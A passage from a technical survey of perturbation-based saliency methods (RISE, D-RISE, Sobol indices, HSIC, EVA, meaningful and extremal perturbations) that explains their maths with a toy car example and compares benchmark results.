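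The ResNet50 deletion score, averaged over the whole validation set, varied by only 0.0005 over three runs, but individual maps can be far less steady. Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which RISE finds the important features but leaves noise across the background. They attribute this partly to the limited number of masks and say it happens especially when objects vary in size.

A later benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), compared 13 methods on eight networks, from ResNet50 to several kinds of vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. In the pointing game, RISE scored between 0.68 and 0.92, and a random point scored 0.61. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.82, behind LIME at 0.94 and Grad-CAM at 0.98. The benchmark's two measures of faithfulness, which track how the output changes as pixels are modified, did not reliably distinguish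 the methods, so the results neither confirm nor overturn RISE's lead in deletion and insertion.

RISE did best in their stability test, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. But its maps were by far the least concentrated. On a Gini-type scale, where 0 means all pixels have equal scores, RISE scored 0.02 to 0.04 and LIME 0.76 to 0.90. A nearly uniform map can easily be stable, as Nishankar and colleagues observe of another method. Every RISE score includes the average output, which could explain the low concentration. In the car example, the raw scores have a Gini coefficient of 0.03, which rises to 0.25 once we subtract the average. However, the benchmark rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed that constant, so the cause remains uncertain.

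Researchers also use RISE as a reference for judging other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid as a black-box control. If a method built for a particular architecture beats RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to the method's fit with that architecture. This inference depends on the quality of the RISE map, since a method could also beat RISE because the map was noisy.

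### D-RISE for object detectors

A classifier returns one probability for a class, but an object detector returns a long list of proposals. Each proposal has a box, a set of class probabilities and often an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. Masking part of the image can move the box, change the class or make the proposal disappear. RISE needs a single number for each mask. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces D-RISE, which computes this number by measuring how closely the detector's output on the masked image matches the original detection.

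For a target detection $t$ and a masked image with proposals $j$, the weight of the mask is

$$w = \max_j \; \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \cos(P_t, P_j) \cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the third, $O_j$, is the objectness score, which is omitted for detectors that don't compute one. A proposal with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal needs high values for all of them to score well. Taking the maximum selects the proposal that best matches the target. The remaining steps are the same as in RISE, and the heatmap is again a weighted sum of masks.

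The same masked images can be used for every detection in a picture, because only the weights differ. With 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, a run on a V100 graphics card took about 70 seconds for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. A finer 30 by 30 grid gave more speckled maps because it needs more masks.

The target can also be an object that the detector missed. Given the object's box and label, the map shows which regions raise the score of the best-matching detection. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had picked up relevant evidence but lost the object at a later step. The maps also showed detectors using context outside the box. For sinks, the area above the box scored highly on average because the tap is usually there and the annotators hadn't counted it as part of the sink.

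To check D-RISE against a known cause, Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the dot. They show examples but give no success rate.

On the COCO validation images with YOLOv3, D-RISE scored 0.97 in the pointing game, against 0.73 for a plain gradient map and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was also higher, at 0.56 against 0.46 and 0.41, but in deletion, where lower is better, it barely beat the gradient map (0.044 against 0.046). These baselines were weak because they explained only the class probability, not the position of the box. Grad-CAM, for instance, tended to highlight every object of a similar category.

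*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews D-RISE and newer methods for explaining object detectors, such as BODEM and D-CLOSE, but still describes such research as scarce compared with the work on classifiers.

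## What do Sobol indices add to random masking?

LIME and RISE both summarise the masked runs by averaging the model's output, while Sobol indices divide up the variance that random masking causes in that output. Each region has a share of the variance, as does each group of regions that acts jointly, so the overlap between the two wheels is measured separately.

Sobol indices are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol and come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how the inputs of a mathematical model affect its output. Physicists and economists used them first. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to image classifiers. Its method keeps the image fixed and uses the mask values as the random inputs.

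### Dividing the variance among regions

Let $X_1$ to $X_d$ be the mask values of $d$ regions, drawn independently of each other. The Hoeffding decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, writes the output as a constant plus one term for every group of regions:

$$f(X) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(X_1, \dots, X_d)$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The term $f_i$ is the amount by which the average shifts once we know the value of $X_i$. The term $f_{ij}$ is whatever remains of the joint effect of regions $i$ and $j$ after we subtract the constant and their separate terms, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Because the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

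$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{u} \mathrm{Var}(f_u)$$

where $u$ runs over all groups of regions.

The car example has a short decomposition. If a fair coin decides each region, and $s_j$ is $+1$ when region $j$ is kept and $-1$ when it is hidden, then

$$f = 0.7 + 0.15\,s_1 + 0.15\,s_2 + 0.15\,s_3 - 0.15\,s_1 s_2$$

This gives 1.0 for the full image and 0.1 for the fully hidden one, as it should. The last term is the correction of 0.15 that LIME's additive surrogate could not make. Each of the four terms has a variance of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, which makes a total of 0.09. (*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) treats this on/off case in general.)

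The Sobol index of a group is its share of the variance, $S_u = \mathrm{Var}(f_u)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. With many regions there are far too many groups to list, so researchers usually report two numbers per region. The first-order index $S_i$ counts only the region's own term. The total index adds every term in which the region takes part:

$$S_{T_i} = \sum_{u \ni i} S_u = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

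where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the mask values except the one for region $i$. The right-hand side says to fix all the other regions, vary region $i$, record the variance and average over the settings of the others.

| Region | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (wheel) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 (wheel) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 (windscreen) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 (sky) | 0 | 0 |

The total indices add up to 1.25 because both wheels' indices include the quarter of the variance that they share. Splitting that quarter equally gives 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1. These are again Shapley values, but here they divide up the variance. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) credits this connection to Owen.

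The same paper calls the need for independent inputs a major limitation of these measures. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) points out that when inputs are dependent, the terms are correlated and their variances no longer sum to the total variance. Masking avoids this problem because the user draws the mask values and can make them independent even when the underlying pixels are not.

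### What the gap between the indices reveals

If a region acts alone, its two indices are equal. A gap between them means the region's effect depends on other regions. In the example, the wheels are the only regions with a gap, so they must be interacting with each other. In a photograph with a hundred regions and dozens of gaps, the indices don't show which regions interact with which.

The indices also don't show what kind of interaction it is. If the classifier needed both wheels, with AND in place of OR, the decomposition would be $0.4 + 0.15\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_1 s_2)$. Apart from the constant, only the sign of the last term has changed. The indices use squared coefficients, so they are exactly the same for both models. Occlusion distinguishes the models, giving each wheel 0 with OR and 0.6 with AND. A user who wants to know whether two regions are interchangeable or jointly necessary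 has to look at the outputs.

The total index is the real addition to LIME and RISE. With fair coin tosses, the first-order index is just LIME's wide-kernel coefficient $\beta_i$ in another form:

$$S_i = \frac{\beta_i^2}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

For a wheel this is $0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25$. The first-order indices therefore rank the regions by the absolute size of their LIME coefficients. The indices sum to 0.75, which is the share of the variance that LIME's additive surrogate accounted for. The remaining quarter is due to the interaction.

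### How the choice of masks changes the indices

Sobol indices depend on the distribution of masks, so a different distribution can change the ranking of the regions. The table gives the indices of regions 1 to 4 under three mask distributions. For masks with intermediate values, the OR in the formula becomes $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, which equals the OR when each input is 0 or 1 and changes gradually in between.

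| Mask values | First-order indices | Total indices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, kept with probability 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25, 0 |
| Any number from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0 |
| 0 or 1, kept with probability 0.9 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.69, 0 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.69, 0 |

When the masks hide only a tenth of the regions, both wheels rarely disappear together and the windscreen becomes the most important region. Partially dimming regions instead of hiding them reduces the interaction from 0.25 to 0.10.

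Fel and colleagues remark that the first-order term approximates occlusion, since both consider one region at a time, but in this example the approximation fails with coin-toss masks and improves as the masks hide less. Occlusion gives the wheels 0 and the windscreen 0.3. With coin-toss masks, the first-order index gives all three the same score because, like LIME, it averages over masks that hide about half of everything else. As the probability of keeping a region approaches 1, the first-order indices approach 0, 0, 1 and 0, which is the same ranking that occlusion gives.

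### Estimating the indices from pairs of masks

Computing the indices directly from their definitions would require far too many queries, because each index involves an average inside another average. Fel and colleagues instead use the Jansen estimator, a shortcut from the sensitivity-analysis literature that compares pairs of masks.

1. They lay an 11 by 11 grid over the image, so $d = 121$, and draw two lists of $N = 32$ masks, $A$ and $B$. Each mask value is a number between 0 and 1.
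2. For every region $i$, they make another list, $C^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing the value for region $i$ with the one from the corresponding mask in $B$.
3. They enlarge the masks to the size of the image, keeping the cell edges sharp, apply them and run the model.
4. They estimate the indices from the squared differences between paired outputs, and then smoothly enlarge the grid of scores into a heatmap.

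The two estimates are

$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(f(B_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2, \qquad \hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the outputs for list $A$. The masks $A_j$ and $C^{(i)}_j$ differ only in region $i$, so any difference between their outputs is due to that region. In the car example with coin tosses, redrawing wheel 1 changes its state half of the time, and this affects the output only if wheel 2 is hidden. The output therefore changes by 0.6 in a quarter of the pairs. Half of the mean squared difference is $0.36/8 = 0.045$, and dividing by the variance of 0.09 gives the total index of 0.5.

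Lists $A$ and $B$ and the 121 lists $C^{(i)}$ contain $N(d+2) = 32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ masks, or about half of the 8,000 that RISE uses. (The total index doesn't use the outputs for $B$, so it could do without 32 of them.)

The masks come from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws. This technique, called quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, speeds up convergence if the model's output changes smoothly enough with the mask.

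A mask $M$ turns the image $x$ into $x \odot M + (1 - M)\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant such as 0 for black. A cell with a mask value of 0.3 keeps 30% of its original intensity and takes 70% from the constant. The paper calls this "inpainting", but it only fades the cell towards a constant colour, without using a generative model. The paper argues that intermediate values explore the model's response more finely than on/off masks do.

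Comparing pairs of masks removes much of the noise that affects RISE. If a region has no effect, like the sky in the example, the two outputs in each pair are identical and its total index is exactly 0 for any $N$. In RISE, the sky's score fluctuates with whatever else the masks hide. The drawback of comparing pairs is that each output from $C^{(i)}$ contributes only to the total index of region $i$, while RISE uses every output for every region.

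The first-order estimate lacks this protection because $B_j$ and $C^{(i)}_j$ share only region $i$. In the car example, with 32 ordinary random draws per list, it ranks the sky above a given wheel in nearly one run in ten. The total-index estimate never ranks the sky higher, and it ties the two in only about one run in 10,000.

### Variance has no sign

A region that lowers the class score adds as much variance as one that raises it by the same amount. If the windscreen in the example subtracted 0.3 instead of adding it, its indices would not change. In a photograph with several objects, the brightest area on the map could therefore mark an object that lowers the class score.

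Fel and colleagues recover the direction by multiplying each total index by the sign of an occlusion test, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without region } i)$. This adds roughly one query per region but brings back the weakness of occlusion. In the car example, hiding one wheel leaves the output unchanged, so the sign is 0 and the signed scores are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0. In a real network the difference is rarely exactly zero, but the sign of a tiny difference may be little better than chance.

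The signed variant did well in the pointing game, where images often contain several kinds of object:

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total | 87.7 | 89.6 | 54.6 | 57.3 |
| Sobol, signed | 89.8 | 86.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

The paper recommends the signed variant for images with several labels and the plain total index for images with one. The table supports this only in part, because the signed variant scored almost three points lower than the plain index on VOC07 with ResNet50. A Sobol map took about 6.4 seconds to compute on a P100 graphics card, compared with 13.2 for RISE and 0.015 for Grad-CAM.

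### Deletion, insertion and convergence in 2021

The main test of faithfulness was the deletion score on 2,000 ImageNet images, with grey replacing the removed pixels. Lower scores are better.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
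| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index beat RISE on all four networks with half the queries. Integrated gradients, which needs white-box access, came close to the total index on ResNet50V2 and beat it on the other three. When Fel and colleagues varied the number of queries on ResNet50V2, the score improved from 0.151 with 492 queries (four masks per list) to 0.123 with 1,968. It stopped improving beyond about 2,500 queries, so the default budget is larger than necessary for this score.

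*Look at the Variance!* takes the gap between the total and first-order indices as evidence that interactions matter. But the first-order estimate is also much noisier at 32 masks per list, and on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 it did worse than removing pixels in random order. This noise could produce much of the gap even if the interactions were weak. The signed variant also did worse than random order on those two networks, which suggests that its signs were often wrong. The occlusion baseline may have been faulty, because it scored 0.350 on ResNet50V2, far worse than random order, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.142 for the earlier ResNet50.

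Insertion, where higher is better, gave the opposite result. On ResNet50V2, the total index scored 0.370, compared with 0.546 for RISE and 0.524 for Grad-CAM. RISE also scored higher than the Sobol method on the other networks. The paper puts these results in its supplement, arguing that insertion mainly tests images far from the original.

Redundant regions may be another reason. In the example, the total index ranks both wheels above the windscreen, which gives a deletion score of 0.51 and an insertion score of 0.74. Placing the windscreen between the wheels worsens deletion to 0.59 but improves insertion to 0.81. The prediction collapses only when both wheels are removed, but restoring one wheel is enough to rebuild it. A method that ranks every redundant part highly should therefore do better on deletion than on insertion.

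The researchers measured convergence as the rank correlation between the scores in a map made with fewer queries and those in a map made with 10,000. They tested 500 images on EfficientNet, with 7 by 7 masks for both methods.

| Queries | Sobol, total | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Each method was compared with its own reference map, so these numbers measure repeatability rather than accuracy. The RISE reference also seems not to have converged. A map from 7,000 masks has only about 20% more noise than one from 10,000, so it should match a stable reference much better than 0.73. Part of the disagreement may be harmless, since small fluctuations can reorder background pixels with nearly equal scores.

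### Words in a film review

Fel and colleagues also tested the method on two classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One was a fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, and the other was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. A word can't be partly masked, so they kept each word whose mask value was above 0.5 and removed the rest. To score the method, they deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 texts, most important first, with lower scores being better.

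| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (one word at a time) | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol, total | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Both Sobol variants beat the gradient methods, but occlusion, the simplest method, scored best. According to the paper, the Sobol masks remove half of the words on average, which often takes out the words that carry the sentiment. When the masks kept about 95% of the words, the signed score on BERT improved to 0.527, practically the same as occlusion's. This fits the example above, where the indices approach occlusion's ranking as the masks hide less. The improvement on this task therefore came from making the method behave more like occlusion, while using more computation than occlusion does.

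The sign hurt on ImageNet but helped here, because a review can contain both praise and criticism. Deleting the words that support the other label raises the score.

### HSIC attribution

The number of queries, $N(d+2)$, grows with the number of regions, $d$. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces the variance with a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can be estimated for every region from the same queries. HSIC measures the dependence between whether a region is hidden and the model's output, and with a suitable choice of kernels it is zero only if the two are independent.

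The masks are again on/off, with each cell of a 7 by 7 grid kept with probability 1/2. For this case the general definition reduces to a comparison between pairs of masks:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(E\big[\ell(y, y') \mid \text{same state of region } i\big] - E\big[\ell(y, y') \mid \text{different states}\big]\Big)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the outputs for two independent masks, and $\ell$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as the outputs differ more. If region $i$ matters, two masks with the same value there tend to give more similar outputs than two with different values. In principle, HSIC can also detect a region that changes the spread of the outputs without changing their average, which the first-order Sobol index would miss.

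HSIC still measures one region at a time, so it is closer to the first-order index than to the total one. With a Gaussian similarity whose width is the median output of 0.7, the car example gives 0.017 for each wheel, 0.015 for the windscreen and 0 for the sky. The two-to-one ratio of the total indices almost disappears. Novello and colleagues show a clearer failure with a function of three inputs that returns 1 only if the first input is low and exactly one of the other two is high. The second and third inputs each have an HSIC of zero, although the output depends on them. All three inputs have a total Sobol index of 2/3.

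To address this, they compute HSIC for pairs of regions and subtract each region's individual value. They choose the kernel so that this subtraction completely removes the regions' individual effects. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and checking them requires no further queries. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Unlike the total Sobol index, the pairwise score shows which regions interact. They picked examples like this one by eye and note that not all images have significant interactions.

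They report these results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, with times measured on a Quadro 8000 graphics card:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| HSIC, 764 queries | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |

HSIC had the best deletion score of all the black-box methods on each of the four networks, while RISE still had the best insertion score. Novello and colleagues think insertion favours RISE because its maps are more spread out. HSIC and the Sobol method also used different grids, so we can't credit the whole improvement over the Sobol method to the new measure.

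RISE also scored better than the Sobol method on deletion for ResNet50 and VGG16, which reverses the 2021 ranking. The gap for VGG16 is 0.003, no larger than the scores' reported errors, and the gap for ResNet50 is 0.007, about twice those errors. The comparison may also mix two sets of images. The paper describes a test on 1,000 images, while the earlier paper used 2,000, yet all eight of its Sobol scores match the earlier ones to three decimal places, so they may have been copied. The evidence that Sobol indices beat RISE on deletion is therefore weaker than the 2021 table suggests.

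For the object detector YOLOv4 on COCO images, HSIC took 34 seconds per map and D-RISE took 155. HSIC did better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634) and worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074). In one image where the detector labelled a zebra as a cat, the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner, and the D-RISE map did not.

### EVA: bounds instead of samples

All the methods so far try only a sample of the possible masks. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) introduced EVA, which covers a whole set of perturbations at once. EVA uses techniques from formal verification to carry bounds on the pixel values through the network, layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed lower bound $\underline{f}$ and upper bound $\overline{f}$ on each class score, valid for every image within a chosen distance of the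 original. EVA is a white-box method because it needs the network's weights.

From these bounds, EVA computes how far another class could possibly overtake the predicted class $c$:

$$\overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}) = \max_{c' \neq c} \overline{f}_{c'}(x, \mathcal{B}) - \underline{f}_c(x, \mathcal{B})$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. If the value is zero or less, no perturbation in the set can make another class overtake $c$. EVA then repeats the calculation with region $u$ held at its original values, and the drop in $\overline{AO}$ is the region's score. A region is important if freezing it leaves much less room to change the decision.

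In the car example, we can treat the 16 masks as the allowed perturbations and find the lowest output they can reach. That output is 0.1 with nothing frozen, 0.7 if one wheel must stay visible and 0.4 if the windscreen must. Each wheel therefore scores 0.6, the windscreen 0.3 and the remaining region 0, so both wheels get full credit. But if the model needed both wheels, each would score 0, because hiding one would bring the output down to 0.1 even with the other frozen. Occlusion does the reverse, failing when either wheel is enough and succeeding when both are necessary.

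The guarantee covers the search over perturbations, but the score is a difference between two upper bounds, which may not be close to the true difference. Tighter bounds gave better maps. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the deletion score improved from 0.148 with the loosest bounds to 0.089 with the tightest, while the best competing method scored 0.185. EVA also perturbs pixel values only slightly, so it measures sensitivity near the original image and not the effect of removing a region.

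The full calculation required too much computation for ImageNet, so the researchers estimated the bounds at a late layer by sampling perturbations and used verification only for the layers after it. This version loses the guarantee. It had the best insertion score in their comparison, at 0.289 against 0.276 for RISE, but several gradient methods beat it on deletion, and 100 maps took 6,454 seconds against 1,215 for RISE.

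### Work since 2024

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes both the Sobol method and EVA, reports tests of attribution maps with users. The maps were good enough to reveal biases in simple settings but of little use for understanding models in complex ones. The husky and wolf study counts as a simple setting because it involved a single conspicuous flaw.

Recent theoretical papers keep the terms of the decomposition instead of reducing them to variances, which preserves their signs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) converts the terms into Shapley values for a single input by dividing each term equally among the features it involves. On the full image in the car example, the terms are 0.15 for each wheel, 0.15 for the windscreen and −0.15 for the pair of wheels. Each wheel therefore gets 0.075, the windscreen 0.15 and the sky 0. These values add up to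 0.3, which is the output for the full image minus the average output of 0.7. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) used attributions of this kind to explain the probability that a network assigned to the digit 3 for black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Other researchers have applied Sobol indices inside networks, for example to the components of transformers in *Beyond Importance* (2026).

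For ordinary image attribution, these estimators now serve mainly as baselines. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods including RISE and HSIC on ImageNet and finds that those that search for the best set of regions are much stronger than those that score regions from a fixed sample of masks.

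## Can the mask be searched for instead of sampled?

A program can also search for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. The search looks for a small set of regions that decides the prediction, rather than estimating how much each region matters on average. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two such sets. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

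The two can look very different. In a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to predict "seal" with more than 90% confidence. Preventing that prediction took a much larger mask, which removed all the evidence for seals.

The car example shows why. Suppose that an output of 0.7 or more preserves the prediction and an output of 0.4 or less destroys it. Keeping either wheel alone gives 0.7, but to reach 0.4 one must hide both. If the model needs both wheels (AND in place of OR), the answers swap:

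| Model | Smallest set to delete | Smallest set to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Either wheel is enough | Both wheels | Either wheel |
| Both wheels are necessary | Either wheel | Both wheels |

Together, the two searches distinguish models that have identical Sobol indices, but each search alone can mislead. With OR, the smallest set to keep contains one wheel and leaves out the other, which is just as good. The windscreen appears in none of these sets, although it affects the output. It appears only if the threshold changes, because an output of 1.0 requires both one wheel and the windscreen.

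### Meaningful perturbations

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let every mask value vary continuously between 0 and 1 and improve the mask by gradient descent. Their "deletion game" looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m_u) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u |\nabla m_u|^{\beta} \;+\; E_\tau\big[f(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big]$$

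where $u$ runs over the pixels and $\Phi$ blurs the image more strongly where the mask is lower.

- The first term is the total amount hidden. Without it, hiding the whole image would usually be a good solution.
- The second term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged masks.
- The third term is the probability of the class on the masked image, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image.

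The "preservation game" instead penalises the amount kept and rewards a high probability. For GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi used $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$, $\beta = 3$ and 300 gradient steps. The search needs the gradient of the output, so it is a white-box method, although they call the classifier a black box.

The result also depends on the starting mask. When the whole car is visible, the gradient for each wheel is zero, for the same reason that occlusion gives it a score of 0, so a search that starts there can only hide the windscreen. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that hides a central circle just large enough to suppress the score by 99%. If the circle covers both wheels, restoring either one would raise the output, so the search keeps them hidden.

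In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the optimised mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. They also measured how much of an image one must blur to suppress the score by 80% to 99%, and their masks led to smaller boxes on average than the competing maps did.

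The method did less well on the pointing game, scoring 37.5% on about 20,000 COCO images, against 44.5% for occlusion and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre. Fong and Vedaldi had expected this, because a minimal region may be a small part of the object or a misleading cue outside it. They also noticed that the method failed on very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties applied to the mask.

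### Masks that fool the model

Searching for a mask with a separate value for every pixel can produce a pattern that disrupts the network without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask should have removed a pole but instead put sharp artefacts in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes barely visible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. These masks are adversarial examples. They reveal a weakness of the network, but they don't show which parts of the photograph it normally uses.

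Random sampling rarely produces such patterns, but an optimiser looks for whatever lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi limit its freedom in several ways. They optimise a mask of only 28 by 28 values and enlarge it smoothly, so there are 784 numbers to adjust instead of 50,176. The smoothness penalty discourages fine detail within that small mask. The random shifts, or jitter, move the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask, which spoils any pattern that depends on exact alignment. They also blur hidden areas, because a constant colour or noise creates sharp contrasts that the optimiser can exploit. (FIDO, which a later section covers, fills them with generated content during the search.)

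To check the result, they blurred and thresholded their masks to simplify them, then replaced the masked regions of 5,000 ImageNet images with a constant colour, noise or blur. The scores fell quickly with all three, including the two that the search had not used. This is good evidence that the masks had found important places, since a finely tuned pattern would probably not survive the simplification.

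### Extremal perturbations

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ remain a problem because they trade a probability against an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. In the car example, suppose we minimize the output plus $\lambda$ for each hidden region, with no smoothness term. The total is 1.0 with nothing hidden, $0.4 + 2\lambda$ with both wheels hidden, and $0.1 + 3\lambda$ with the wheels and the windscreen hidden. Hiding all three gives the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below 0.3, and hiding nothing does when it is above 0.3, so no weight makes the two wheels the single best answer. If we fix the size at two regions and minimize only the output, the best answer is the two wheels.

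Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the mask's area at a chosen share $a$ of the image and search for the mask of that area that keeps the class score highest. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list that has a share $1 - a$ of zeros followed by ones. The penalty is the squared difference between the two lists. They set its weight as high as the computation allows, and at that level the exact weight has little effect on the mask.

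They also replace the smoothness penalty with a guarantee. The optimiser adjusts a small mask $\bar m$, and the full mask is

$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\,\bar m(v)$$

where $k$ is a disc that is flat in the middle and fades towards its edge. The mask can't change faster than the disc does. An ordinary blur would also smooth it, but would pull isolated ones below 1.

The last step is to repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and take the smallest area whose masked image scores at least as high as the full image. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Fong and colleagues found that, for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the smallest sufficient area. In the pointing game on VOC07 with VGG16, the method scored 88.0%, compared with 86.9%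 for RISE.

Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask could reach the same score. That would follow if the optimiser always found the best mask for each area, but gradient descent can stop at a mask that is only better than similar masks. The reported area is therefore an upper limit on the smallest area that could reach that score.

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, also point out that because the search starts afresh for each area, the mask can jump from one part of the image to another as the area grows. They train one small network per image that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and returns the mask value, which makes the masks change more gradually. However, networks trained from different initial weights sometimes produced masks that didn't overlap at all, each a plausible explanation.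 To find such alternatives deliberately, Byra and Skibbe add a penalty for overlap with earlier masks. In the car example, a second search with this penalty would find the other wheel.

### Networks that predict the mask

Dabkowski and Gal avoid a new search for every image by training a second network to predict the mask. The training objective favors a smooth, small mask that selects enough of the image to preserve the classifier's prediction and leaves too little outside it to support that prediction. In the car example, only a mask with both wheels would meet the last two requirements.

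Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a separate masking network for each classifier, using 250,000 ImageNet images. At first, the network ignored the requested class and always selected the main object, so they requested a false class 30% of the time and penalised any mask it produced in response. They also replaced the hidden pixels with a blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not learn masks that worked for only one type of replacement.

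Training the masking network requires the classifier's gradients, but afterwards the network runs alone and processes more than 100 images per second. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, boxes drawn around its masks missed the object in 36.9% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed central box.

Sharp outlines are weak evidence about the classifier, though. A masking network trained on so many photographs may learn what objects of each class look like and outline the whole object even where the classifier relies on only part of it. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their masking network might have biases. Users can check a predicted mask by querying the classifier twice, once with the selected area kept and once with it removed.

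### Greedy search over regions

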